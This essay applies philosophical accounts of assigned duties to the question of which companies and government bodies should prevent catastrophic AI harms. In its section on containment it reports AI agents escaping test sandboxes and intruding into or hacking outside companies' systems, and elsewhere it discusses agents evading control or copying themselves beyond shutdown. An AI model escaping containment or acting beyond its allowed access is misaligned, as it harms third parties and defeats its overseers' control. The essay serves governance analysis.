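# Allocating responsibility for preventing catastrophic AI harms among institutions

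## The duty to prevent AI catastrophes, its tasks and the institutions involved

Allocating responsibility for preventing catastrophic AI harms means dividing among companies, governments and other bodies the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing death or destruction on a large scale. Moral philosophers are interested in what justifies placing a burden that concerns everyone on one body rather than another. Lawmakers and engineers face a more practical problem, because the work consists of many separate tasks, and an institution well placed to do one may have no means of doing another.

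The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which a small number of companies train at great expense. Companies increasingly run them as agents, programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, using tools such as a web browser, with little human intervention. As of December 2026, no single body of law settles who must prevent these systems from causing catastrophic damage. California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes, and the European Union has its AI Act. Much of what these laws don't cover depends on agreements between companies and government testers, or on companies' public promises.

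### What counts as a catastrophic AI harm

American state laws now set numerical thresholds for catastrophic AI risk. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property losses above $1 billion, in a single incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same figures and excludes falls in the value of a company's shares from property losses. Illinois lawmakers adopted a nearly identical definition in July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

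Under these statutes, the harm must be large enough and must also come about in one of three ways. A model may give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It may, without meaningful human supervision, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it may evade the control of its developer or user.

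The wording on cyberattacks seems to exclude an attack on a power grid in which a gang closely directs a model, although California's legislators named AI-enabled hacking among the dangers they had in mind. This exclusion is unhelpful for deciding who should prevent what, because an attack harms just as many people whether or not someone supervises the model. A better working definition of a catastrophic AI harm keeps the scale but drops the condition about supervision. It covers any single incident to which a frontier model materially contributes and which kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The main causes are misuse, where people use a model to build a weapon or mount a cyberattack, and loss of control, where a system acts in ways that its developer or user did not intend and cannot readily stop.

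Fifty casualties is a low threshold (a single airliner crash can exceed it). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, sets a much higher one. It defines catastrophic and existential risks as those with widespread consequences that are difficult to reverse and that may threaten humanity's long-term survival. This definition is closer to what many people fear, but the statutory numbers let a company assess beforehand whether a scenario would cross the threshold, and let a court check afterwards whether an event did.

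The difference between the two definitions matters for allocating responsibility. A large company, its insurers and a court can together handle a loss of $1 billion. No one will be able to collect damages after an event that threatens humanity's survival, so any protection against it must come from duties that institutions perform beforehand. The conference's experts also concede that the conditions that could trigger the worst cases remain poorly understood, so lawmakers have to assign these duties without knowing exactly what they are guarding against.

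Some harms fall outside both accounts or fit them poorly. Ten thousand small frauds are not a single incident, however much money they cost in total. California excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, and the conference excludes military settings, so both leave out much of the military use of AI.

### General duties, assigned duties and responsibility

Most people accept that they have some duty to help prevent mass death if they can. This is a general duty, meaning one that everyone has toward everyone. In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, an article on what states owe their own citizens, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (1988) describes general duties as ones we have toward people merely because they are people. A bystander, a government minister and the head of an AI company all have the general duty to help prevent an AI catastrophe,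 but none of them can work out from that duty alone what specific actions to take.

An assigned duty is a part of a general duty that a law, contract, office or custom has given to one particular agent. Goodin holds that the special duties of lifeguards, doctors and states are general duties distributed in this way. California law, for example, assigns part of the general duty to help prevent disaster, which does not itself specify who must act or by when. Under that law, a frontier AI developer that discovers a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

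Whoever is assigned a duty has forward-looking responsibility, which means they must make sure the task gets done but need not do it themselves. For example, a developer that hires a security firm to guard its computers must still make sure they are guarded.

In everyday speech, "responsible" can mean "having a task", "to blame" or "liable to pay", and someone can be responsible in one of these senses but not the others. *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers*, an article on research ethics, gives "It is your responsibility to analyse those blood samples" as an example of responsibility for a task. Suppose a technician with this task starts it properly, but a power cut ruins the samples. She had forward-looking responsibility for the analysis, but it would be unreasonable to blame her for not completing it. The hospital did nothing wrong either, but it may still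 have to compensate the patient if the law places such losses on hospitals.

Legal theorists similarly distinguish prospective responsibility for future events from retrospective responsibility for past ones. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* summarises the view of the legal scholar Peter Cane, who considers the two equally important because the law exists to prevent bad conduct as well as to punish it. In ordinary life the two support each other. Drivers take care partly because they will have to pay for a crash, and assigning responsibility clearly beforehand makes it easier to place blame afterwards. This support weakens as the possible harm grows, because a company that could never pay for a catastrophe stands to lose less than the victims do.

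### The tasks of prevention

Seven tasks cover most of the work of prevention, and they follow roughly the life of a model.

The earliest task is to limit dangerous capabilities during training. A developer can keep material on pathogens or hacking out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or halt a training run when tests reveal an ability the developer does not know how to manage. Only the developer directly controls the training run. But a regulator could decide at what level an ability becomes too dangerous, since that is a separate task from measuring the ability. California leaves this decision to large developers, which must publish how they define their thresholds.

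Containment means keeping a model under test inside a sandbox, a closed environment from which it cannot act on the outside world. Containment failures at two companies became public in July 2026. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during an evaluation and intruded into several outside systems, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. The agent ran on two OpenAI models, one of them an internal prototype, and OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after what it called a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic and its partner both had a part in containment, and the failure seems to have arisen in the coordination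 between them.

A third task is to secure the model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who steals a copy can run the model without the developer being able to monitor it. The developer is primarily responsible for protecting the weights, but a cloud provider shares that responsibility when they are stored in its data centre, and an intelligence agency could take responsibility for countering foreign spies. Some developers publish their weights, which removes the need for secrecy but also most of the developer's power to monitor or stop the model, because many others can modify and redistribute their own copies.

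AI companies usually decide whether to release their own models, but a government can also make that decision. In 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Trump administration lifted the controls around the end of June.

Once a model is in use, someone has to watch for signs that a customer is designing a weapon or that an agent is misbehaving. The developer can do this for people who use its own service. A business that builds a product on the model knows more about its customers, and a cloud provider may notice things that neither can see.

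Stopping an AI system can mean slowing it, suspending it or shutting it down. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to do all three. Maintaining that ability is a separate task from ordering its use, and a regulator or judge could have the authority to give that order instead of the developer.

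Emergency response begins when the other tasks have failed, and it often falls to organizations that had no part in building the model. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion five days before OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own, and the defenders used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to contain the breach. That month the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse led by the Treasury Department that helps agencies, infrastructure operators and AI companies fix the software flaws that advanced models discover. In a biological attack, hospitals and public health agencies would be the main responders, and an AI company could offer them little beyond its records of users and their queries.

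The tasks depend on one another, so even if one institution performs its task well, a catastrophe can still happen because another institution failed at its own. A careful decision not to release a model achieves little if somebody then steals the weights, and a shutdown order is useless against an agent that has already copied itself elsewhere.

### The institutions

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in the United States. The three state laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and place heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Different parts of a developer can hold different tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes a voluntary White House agreement of September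 29, 2026, under which companies should have controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them, and an independent board committee that oversees all of these.

Cloud providers rent out the data centres where many developers train and run their models. Some, such as Google and Microsoft, also develop their own models.

Outside evaluators test AI companies' models or audit the companies themselves. They have mostly worked by invitation, but Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California and New York have no such requirement (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

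In the US federal government, frontier models are tested by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards so that its staff could see what the models were able to do. CAISI works through agreements with companies and cannot give them orders, though the Commerce Department can, at least through export controls.

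The three states' laws define the danger in nearly the same way, but different kinds of state agency administer them. California uses its Office of Emergency Services and Illinois its Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, both of which plan for disasters. New York uses an office inside its financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services. In New York and Illinois, the state attorney general seeks penalties in court when a developer breaks the rules.

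Abroad, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government and, like CAISI, has no direct regulatory powers.

Courts decide who must pay after a harm, and can sometimes order a company to stop an activity before it causes one. Insurers agree in advance to cover part of a loss, and can require precautions as a condition of cover.

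The blocking of Anthropic's models illustrates how poorly these institutions can work together. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI had apparently tested one of the models only days earlier, yet its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision. The people with the authority to decide mostly did so without the expertise of CAISI, which had no authority itself. Arrangements like this raise two questions. The first is which institution should hold each task, and on what grounds. The second is who must step in when that institution is unable or unwilling to perform its task, who pays, and what duties the others still have.

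## Why a general duty should be assigned, and what force the assignment has

Everyone already has a duty to help prevent an AI catastrophe. Goodin explains why assigning parts of such a duty to a few institutions can do more than excuse everyone else. But he was writing about states and their citizens, and not all of his account applies to AI companies and their regulators.

### The argument for assigning duties

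Goodin calls his account the assigned responsibility model. It has four steps:

1. Everyone has general duties toward everyone else, both to avoid harming people and to help them.
2. Some of these duties call for tasks that people perform better if they divide the work and make particular agents responsible for particular parts.
3. Where that is so, people ought to divide the work and assign the parts.
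4. An assigned duty takes all its moral force from the general duty behind it.

Lichtenberg (2010) observes in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the "New Harms"* that nobody disputes the duty not to harm others, but the existence of a duty to aid them is controversial. *The Universal Scope of Positive Duties Correlative to Human Rights* (2018) defends general duties to help by analogy with duties to refrain. Both kinds of duty perform the same function in securing human rights, so if everyone has the duties to refrain, there is reason to think that everyone has the duties to act as well.

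According to online reading notes, the political philosopher Henry Shue takes a more cautious view in *Mediating Duties* (1988). He argues that a universal right to food cannot give every adult a duty to feed every child, because hardly anyone could afford it. He therefore considers dividing the work necessary, not just efficient. His worry about cost has less force for AI. Feeding a second child costs about as much as feeding the first, but a company that protects a dangerous model from theft protects the whole world for what it would cost to protect one city.

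Goodin's main example for dividing the work is a swimmer drowning off a crowded beach. If only one person could reach the swimmer, the general duty to rescue would fall directly on that person. But hundreds of people are watching, and none of them is obviously closer or stronger than the others, or related to the swimmer. If they all plunge in, they will obstruct one another and several may drown. If the beach has an appointed lifeguard, however, the duty to rescue falls on her. The people who appointed her no doubt wanted a good swimmer, but her special duty comes from the appointment and not from her ability, so an Olympic champion sunbathing nearby doesn't have it.

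Dividing a general duty also helps because people specialise, and because some jobs require more information about a single case than anyone could hold about all of them. A hospital gives each patient a particular doctor instead of having every doctor spend a little time on every patient. In court, the adversarial system works only if each side has an advocate. Similarly, a frontier AI developer's engineers know their own model in more detail than any outsider could know every model on the market, and an evaluator whose only job is to find faults will probably look harder than the people who built the model.

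The general duty doesn't always determine who should do which part of the work. Goodin accepts that some further principle must settle this, and that the principle is often largely arbitrary. Shue wants more, since he thinks people will demand a reason for how the work is divided, although he also warns against a "hopeless quest" for some prior connection between each helper and each person helped. An arbitrary division is tolerable when the burden is light, as with a rota for washing up, but it is much harder to defend to a company that must spend hundreds of millions of dollars on security. Shue seems right about burdens of that size.

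### What follows for lifeguards, regulators and bystanders

Once a lifeguard is on duty, other people on the beach should normally leave rescues to her. Goodin makes an exception only for clear and gross incompetence, since a crowd is more likely to obstruct a mediocre lifeguard than to improve on her. People can defer to the lifeguard only if they know who she is. In the first days after Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 intrusion, outsiders could hardly have left the work to the responsible company, OpenAI, because it had not yet come forward.

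Goodin leaves the reassignment of a responsibility to another level and another forum. An incompetent lifeguard should lose her job, for example, but the crowd should not debate this while someone is drowning. In AI policy, a legislature can move the decision about whether to release a model from developers to a regulator. A rival company or a worried engineer may campaign for that change, but neither may take over the decision.

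An assignment is only a means of discharging the general duty, so those who make it must also supply what the task requires. Goodin says that if some states must care for many more people than their resources allow, the world should reallocate the resources or the responsibilities. By the same reasoning, a legislature that tells an agency to oversee frontier developers owes it the staff, information and legal powers to do so. If the legislature withholds these, it shares the blame when the agency fails.

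If a state still can't discharge its responsibilities, Goodin thinks others should either reconstitute or assist it. Critics objected that a poor state might then have to volunteer to become a rich state's colony. He replies that this would follow only if its citizens had no strong interest in governing themselves and if the colonial power really looked after them. Those conditions are also a useful test of a country's reliance on American or British AI evaluators when it has none of its own. Its people may reasonably want a say in which risks they run, and the foreign evaluators may look mainly for dangers to their own countries.

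Goodin uses a hospital case to show what happens when an assignment fails altogether. Through a clerical error, a hospital admits an acutely ill man without putting him on any doctor's list. The doctors still can't ignore him, because they are now all responsible for him. Goodin says the same of anyone whose assigned protector turns out to be unwilling or unable to protect them. The duty returns to everyone, since everyone held it before it was assigned.

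But "all the doctors" are in much the same position as the crowd on the beach. Goodin concedes that a refugee has a claim on states as a group but not on any particular state. He also holds that a state does no wrong by taking the refugee in, and that no state may press its own citizens' claims hard at the expense of people who have no protector. A firmer duty requires someone to decide in advance who takes over, and Goodin recommends back-up responsibilities for this. Without them, he warns, onlookers may stand by while the lifeguard botches the rescue.

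He makes a more demanding point in a footnote. If everyone at the seaside wants to bathe without a duty to rescue drowning swimmers, they have a duty to appoint a lifeguard. It follows that companies and governments that would rather concentrate on building and using AI can't excuse themselves on the grounds that no agency is responsible for a danger, if they did nothing to create such an agency.

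### From protecting people to preventing a hazard

Goodin uses assignments to match each person, such as a swimmer, patient or citizen, to a protector. An AI catastrophe could threaten people in many countries at once, so each task of prevention needs to be matched to an institution instead. Human rights advocates already take this approach. *Legal Duties*, from the Center for Economic and Social Rights (CESR), illustrates a government's duty to protect people with laws that prohibit companies from releasing hazardous chemicals. The government owes this duty to the people the chemicals could harm, and fulfills it by regulating the companies.

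The change does make gaps in the assignment harder to notice. An unlisted hospital patient can complain, but nobody may notice that no institution has the task of tracing copies of a model across other people's servers until someone needs it done. It is also harder to tell when an institution has failed. A lifeguard's failure is obvious because the swimmer is still drowning, whereas a developer may fail by designing a test badly months before any harm occurs. If outsiders are allowed to step in only after clear and gross incompetence, they will often be too late unless somebody has been inspecting the developer's work all along.

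Crowding is less of a problem for some tasks. Two evaluators who test the same model separately need not get in each other's way, and one may catch what the other missed. Stopping a network of escaped agents is more like a rescue, where Goodin says that any one doctor is better than all of them at once. An operator who wipes one machine could destroy the records that another operator needs to find the remaining copies. Whether dividing the work improves it therefore depends on the task.

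National borders are a poor basis for assigning responsibility for preventing catastrophic AI harms. Most states have no frontier developer within their jurisdiction and cannot inspect or stop a model trained abroad. They are responsible for protecting their citizens but lack the means, so by Goodin's principle other states owe them either assistance or a different division of the work.

A more basic difference is that the lifeguard did not put the swimmer in danger, whereas a frontier developer creates the danger that it may be the institution best able to prevent.

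### Not causing a catastrophe, and protecting others from one

Shue's earlier book *Basic Rights* (1980) makes a distinction that the beach and hospital examples leave out. Enderle (2015), in *'Business and Human Rights' from Donaldson to Ruggie*, summarises it as one between duties to avoid depriving people of a right, to help protect them from being deprived of it, and to aid them once they have been. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company's test environment and disables equipment in several hospitals, killing patients. The company has deprived those patients of their lives. A regulator that should have inspected the test environment but didn't has failed to protect them. If nobody moves the surviving patients elsewhere, the emergency services have failed to aid them.

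The duties to protect and to aid are suitable for assignment, for the reasons that apply on the beach, but the duty to avoid harm is not. Hundreds of bathers can all refrain from drowning a swimmer without getting in one another's way, and a lifeguard's presence doesn't permit any of them to drown one. *Human Rights and Assigned Duties* (Kolstad 2007) makes a similar distinction between unconditional duties, such as not directly violating people's rights, which bind every agent whatever others do, and conditional duties, which come from a division of moral labour. Under that division, when one agent fails to do its duty, the back-up duties of others take effect.

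A developer therefore keeps its duty not to cause a catastrophe under any division of labour. If its model breaks out of a test environment that a partner built and a regulator approved, and into other companies' systems, the developer is not excused because others were responsible for containment. A government can't cancel the duty either, at least toward people abroad. Goodin notes that American law at the time capped the liability of nuclear operators at $560 million. If a reactor in Detroit had melted down and polluted Canada, international law would not have let the cap limit what Canadians could recover. He takes such rules as evidence that a general duty toward everyone persists after states have divided up special responsibilities.

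For an AI company, though, avoiding harm takes security staff, months of testing and a great deal of money, so the duty partly resembles other tasks that institutions might divide among themselves. Shue points out that protecting even the right to be left alone costs money. But a developer that lacks the money or skill to contain a model can decline to train or release it, an option that a weak swimmer sent to a rescue doesn't have. Inability is therefore a poor excuse for creating a danger, even if it may excuse a failure to protect people from a danger that someone else created. The developer loses this option once it has published the model's weights or a thief has stolen them, so it has to meet most of the duty before then.

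Developers also rarely know that a model will kill anyone, but they do impose a risk on other people. A duty to impose no risk at all would forbid most of modern industry, so the duty must be to keep the risk below an acceptable level. A government can assign a regulator to set that level and an evaluator to measure the risk, but keeping the risk below that level remains the developer's duty.

Misuse blurs the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it. When a terrorist uses a model to design a pathogen, the terrorist kills people, and the developer seems only to have failed to protect them. The developer could share that duty to protect with others, such as the companies that synthesise DNA. But a developer whose model supplies the decisive expertise does more than fail to protect people. The stronger its evidence that the model gives such help, the closer releasing the model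 comes to causing the harm.

The distinction matters most when AI companies argue, as they often do, that if they slow down, a less careful rival will get there first. Kolstad holds that a company can't depart from an unconditional duty by citing its competitors' misconduct. A developer might reply that it is not making excuses, because its presence at the frontier lowers the total risk. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether the developer must answer for results or for its own actions. *Moral Responsibilities and Duties*, a text on global ethics, quotes another of Goodin's papers: "Duties dictate actions. Responsibilities dictate results." A company that answers only for the total result may add some risk of its own to prevent a larger one, but a company with a duty concerning its own actions may not, at least beyond the acceptable level. Goodin's model doesn't settle which standard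 applies, since it starts from general duties of both kinds. Holding developers to a duty concerning their own actions seems safer in practice, because every developer in a race can believe that it is the careful one.

### Whether special relationships have moral weight of their own

If an assigned duty takes all its force from a general one, it seems to have none of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* raises this objection against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. Suppose someone can either do a friend some good or do a stranger slightly more. Side effects aside, a consequentialist must favour the stranger and can find no reason to favour the friend. Most people disagree, and they also think it wrong to break a promise merely because slightly more good would come of breaking it. Friendships and promises seem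 to matter in themselves, not just as ways to distribute help efficiently.

Some philosophers extend this idea to citizens. Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, grounds special duties in intrinsically valuable attachments, including those of national communities. Seglow (2010), in *Associative Duties and Global Justice*, argues that citizens who vote, pay taxes and serve on juries together have a morally valuable relationship, and that the resulting duties persist even when weightier concerns override them.

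In reply to an earlier article by Miller, Goodin says that they largely agree in practice. Institutions should respect whatever national feelings people have, and if members of a group enjoy helping one another, that is a good reason to give them responsibility for one another. But he denies that the feelings create the duties. He also points out that states treat foreigners better than citizens in some ways, since a state may conscript and tax its own citizens living abroad but not foreigners living there. A theory that special relationships simply strengthen every duty can't explain this. Treating a country as a club whose members accept burdens in return for benefits might explain it, but would also allow the country to expel people born with severe disabilities, which almost nobody thinks right.

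His reply is more convincing for institutions than for friends. Few people think the bond between the European Commission's AI Office and the public is valuable in itself. If the AI Office is bad at its job, giving the job to another body doesn't betray anyone the way abandoning a friend does. The objection is therefore much weaker when applied to the bodies that divide up AI safety work.

An institution still shouldn't drop its assigned duty whenever it sees slightly more good to be done elsewhere, because others rely on it. Bathers swim further out because there is a lifeguard, and hospitals may spend less on their own defences because a government agency has promised to warn them of attacks. Goodin can count this reliance as a reason, under the general duty itself, to keep to the assignment. But the strength of the case for keeping to it depends on how good the assignment is. He holds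 that general duties can override assigned ones at least at the margins or in exceptional circumstances, and much more often where the work is badly divided. He thinks the present division of the world into states is so imperfect that it is often wrong to put compatriots first.

Goodin and Miller still disagree about how much a state must help foreigners. Miller holds that duties not to harm require strict impartiality, so a government may not violate foreigners' basic rights even to secure large benefits for its own citizens. On both his view and Goodin's, a state may not expose the rest of the world to serious danger in order to win an AI race. But Miller thinks the duty to help foreigners whose own protectors have failed is comparatively weak and generally secondary to social justice at home. If a third country's developer endangered people in a state that could not protect itself, the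 United States would owe that state's citizens more under Goodin's model than under Miller's. Few states can control a frontier developer, so the choice between the two theories may have its largest practical effect in such cases.

### Companies as bearers of assigned duties

Much business ethics derives a company's duties from its relationships with its stakeholders, meaning groups such as shareholders, employees, customers and the local community. Cappelen (2004), in *Two approaches to stakeholder identification*, tests several accounts of what makes these groups special, including contracts, economic cooperation and shared community, and finds that none justifies the usual list. He prefers to assign duties to whichever agent is best placed to fulfil them. On this view, employees and customers count as stakeholders because the company is better placed than most to look after them.

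Cappelen's approach suits AI better than the stakeholder list does. A farmer in Peru who has never used a chatbot shares no contract, trade or community with a developer in San Francisco, but a pathogen designed with that developer's model could kill her. Cappelen's approach includes her because it starts from general duties.

Business groups have tried to place the duties entirely on governments. In response to draft United Nations norms for companies, the international federations of employers and chambers of commerce argued that only the state, and not private persons, has human rights obligations (IOE and ICC 2004). The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) instead give states a duty to protect people's rights and companies a responsibility to respect them. Companies have this responsibility whether or not the state fulfils its duty, and it includes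 "do no harm", according to Global NAPs, a website about national plans for applying the principles. This division is roughly the one that Shue's distinction suggests, with protection assigned to the state and every company still bound by the duty not to harm.

The business ethicist Thomas Donaldson had earlier asked somewhat more of companies. According to a set of university course notes, *Thomas Donaldson, Rights in the Global Market (1990)*, he holds that corporations must avoid depriving people of their rights and must help protect them from others, but need not aid those already deprived, while governments and citizens have all three duties. Under this view, AI developers would have to guard against misuse by their customers, but most emergency response would fall to public agencies, which are better equipped for it. Developers should still have to pay for damage they caused, since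 compensating their own victims is different from aiding strangers.

How much a company must do also depends on its government. Cappelen would assign more to companies where the government is weak or unwilling to do its part, and Kolstad likewise thinks that a state's failure to meet its own duties can activate a company's duties to protect. A frontier developer in a country without AI legislation would then have to commission outside tests that a regulator might otherwise have carried out. Companies could also gain public powers that no voter gave them, and could do so by keeping the government weak. Kolstad therefore adds an unconditional duty not to undermine the division of labour, for example through corruption or tax evasion. Hiding test results from a regulator would surely breach this duty. Lobbying against a regulator's budget is harder to judge, because companies are allowed to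 take part in politics, but a developer that helped to weaken its regulator has little ground to complain about the extra duties it acquires as a result.

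## Grounds for choosing who bears which duty

Dividing duties between companies and governments makes sense only if both can have duties. Some groups can't, possibly including "the AI industry".

### Which groups can have a duty

Stephanie Collins (2019), in *The Tripartite Model*, sorts groups into three kinds. A collective has a group decision procedure that works fairly consistently and can take account of moral considerations. A coalition has no such procedure, but its members openly share a goal and tend to help one another pursue it. Any other set of agents is a combination, and her examples include the international community. She holds that only collectives can have duties of their own. Part of her reason seems to be that agents use duties to decide what to do, and coalitions and combinations don't make decisions as groups.

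A group can easily qualify as a collective. Its members must have committed themselves, at least tacitly, to abiding by the results of a shared decision procedure. The group's decisions must come from what members say and do, but be more than the sum of the decisions they make for themselves. Carrying out those decisions must require actions by members that also count as the group's actions. Three friends at the beach who talk until they agree on lunch meet all these conditions. Collins adds that they may end up with pizza none of them wanted, if each misjudges what the others would like. Nearby sunbathers who keep their towels a polite distance apart may share a goal, but they are at most a coalition because nobody decides anything for all of them.

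Frontier developers qualify as collectives that can have duties. If a developer's managers decide to remove papers on pathogens from the training data, the engineer who deletes them acts for the company even if she thinks the removal is pointless. CAISI seems to qualify too. It belongs to the Commerce Department, but one collective can be a member of another, as the House of Commons is of the United Kingdom. Collins holds that when a collective has a duty, each member has a duty to use her own role to help the group fulfil it.

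The AI industry as a whole has no procedure for making decisions. It may not even be a coalition, because each developer wants to be ahead of the others. Two tennis players who each want to win don't share a goal, and Collins says the same of bankers, who may each want only their own bank to survive. AI companies may well share a narrower goal, such as defeating a bill, as oil lobbyists share the goal of oil-friendly policy. But that would only make them a coalition, and a coalition can't have a duty. The companies could have a duty together if they set up a body with the power to suspend training at every member company and committed themselves to obeying it.

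On Collins's account, saying that the AI industry must prevent a catastrophe can only mean that each company must take steps towards preventing it, in response to what the others do. If prevention requires every developer to pause a certain kind of training, each might have a duty to propose or join the pause, but none has a duty to bring about a general pause, because none can. A legislature that wants somebody to be responsible for the result must therefore choose a collective with enough power to achieve it, or create one.

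Some philosophers, including Bill Wringe and Gunnar Björnsson, think that even unorganised groups can have duties. Their view is attractive where no member could do what is needed alone, since otherwise nobody would seem to have a duty to do it. But it makes little difference to lawmakers, because even if the AI industry as a whole had a duty, a regulator could only give orders to individual companies.

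### Five grounds for assigning a duty

Several collectives could usually take on a given task, so lawmakers need grounds for choosing among them. Miller (2001), in *Distributing responsibilities*, asked who must put a bad situation right when many agents could, and proposed looking for connections between the people in need and their possible helpers. Collins, in *Distributing States' Duties*, lists the connections Miller identified, which include causing the situation, being to blame for it, being able to remedy it, benefiting from it, and belonging to the same community as the victims.

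The list needs some changes before we can apply it to a catastrophe that hasn't happened. At that stage, the important ground is who is creating the risk, and community ties between institutions carry little weight. Two other grounds matter a great deal in practice: how little money or effort an agent would need to prevent the harm, and what authority or role it already has.

**Causing the risk.** Miller (2009), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, imagines a polluter who has no reason to think the waste he pours into a river is harmful. He isn't to blame for the damage, but once it comes to light he must repair it or pay compensation. Miller calls this outcome responsibility and distinguishes it from moral responsibility, which requires that the agent knew or should have known about the harm. He allows exceptions where the causal link is very indirect, or where the polluter can show large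 benefits to the wider community. AI developers would probably claim both exceptions, pointing to customers who misused their models and to the scientific research the models made possible.

Miller also discusses harms to which many agents contribute. In his example, ten travellers hire a single camel, which collapses when the ninth loads her bags. He holds all ten responsible because anyone could have predicted the collapse and the ninth traveller had no choice but to add her load. He thinks early emitters of greenhouse gases were different, since they knew little about the danger and their successors could have cut back. AI developers fall between these cases. Each can predict that its rivals will build stronger models, so none can easily disclaim a share of the total risk. But a later developer, unlike the ninth traveller, can choose not to add to that risk.

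Causation alone picks out too many agents. *Responsibility and Severe Poverty* (Wenar 2007) notes that a rear-end collision may depend on the trailing driver's position, the lead driver's braking, a rabbit on the road and a crying baby. An AI catastrophe would have as many causes, including the chips and published research that the developer used. It is also often uncertain whether an agent contributed at all. *Applying the contribution principle* (Barry 2005) compares this problem with the one courts solve by setting burdens and standards of proof. AI legislators must similarly decide whether a developer has to show that its model is safe or a regulator has to show that it is dangerous.

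**Capacity.** On this ground, the duty goes to whoever is most able to carry it out. *The Capacity to Aid* (Ballivian 2019) quotes and disputes Miller's view that this idea mixes effectiveness with the burden on the person who acts. In Miller's example, the strongest swimmer on a beach may also be a fearful man for whom a rescue would be an ordeal. Miller doubts that he must go if someone slightly weaker could go with much less burden. Ballivian replies that burden isn't part of capacity. Two bathers who are equally likely to save a child have the same capacity, even if one is in a swimsuit and the other would ruin her work clothes. It does seem better to keep the two apart, because a developer that says it can't contain its agents may only mean that containing them is expensive.

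If capacity were the only ground for assigning duties, the developer with the best security team would have to guard all its rivals' models. Wenar considers a similar rule, under which Bill Gates would have to fund the country's police and fire services until he was no longer its richest man. He rejects it because a society with that rule would be less productive and have worse police and fire services. Likewise, AI companies would have less reason to become good at security if each improvement required them to take on another company's work.

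**Benefit.** Miller argues that people who claim the advantages of their country's past development should also accept the associated costs. Similar reasoning would apply to shareholders and to the cloud providers that charge for training runs. But benefit is a better guide to who should pay than to who should act, since an investor who profited from AI shares may not know how to build a sandbox.

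**Ease of prevention.** Wenar believes one principle explains nearly all everyday judgments about who must avert a threat. The duty falls on the agent who can avert it most easily, unless doing so would burden that agent excessively. Drivers must avoid hitting the car in front because they can see it, and powerboats must give way to sailing ships because powerboats are easier to steer. People with guns must refrain from shooting others because that is much easier than everyone else wearing body armour. What counts as excessive depends on the size of the threat. Nobody has to risk drowning to save one child, but a country under invasion expects its young men to risk their lives. If the danger is mass death, a developer will therefore find it hard to argue that a large security bill is excessive.

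A related idea in law comes from Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which argued that the cost of accidents should fall on the party that could avoid them most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". Wenar is concerned with who must act, whereas Calabresi was mainly concerned with who should pay, because the prospect of paying gives that party a reason to take care.

A duty may fall to someone because of their **authority or role**, as when an agency has the legal power to give an order or a lifeguard has been appointed to a post. Wenar explains most roles as a way to reduce the overall burden of preventing harm. Drivers on a motorway would be in great danger if they had to work out at every moment which of them could most easily avoid a crash. The law therefore always makes the trailing driver responsible, even in the odd case where the lead driver could have avoided the crash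 more easily. A fire service also divides duties by role. Taxpayers fund it, city officials train and equip the crews, and the crews fight the fires without first working out which firefighter is the most skilled or enthusiastic.

Roles also let people know in advance how to avoid a burden. Someone who doesn't want a parent's duties can avoid having a child, and a company that doesn't want a frontier developer's duties can stay below the legal threshold for training. But a role can't be the original reason for assigning a duty, because a legislature that has not yet appointed anyone must choose on some other basis.

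### When the grounds conflict

Collins shows that the strongest ground for assigning a duty depends on the situation. If a mountaineer is badly hurt and may need carrying, the strongest member of the team should take him down. If the injury is slight, his closest friend might be the better companion, and if a teammate caused it, perhaps she should help him to make amends. A teammate who caused the fall, is the injured man's sister and climbs superbly has all of these connections, so she is plainly the one to help.

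The grounds for assigning duties conflict especially awkwardly when an AI model's weights are published, because each ground points to a different institution. Suppose a developer releases a model that anyone can download, and people later discover that it gives expert help with nerve agents. The developer created the risk but can't recall the copies. The cloud providers that host many of the copies can delete those fairly easily. Thousands of businesses have benefited from the free model, and only a court or government may have the authority to order its removal.

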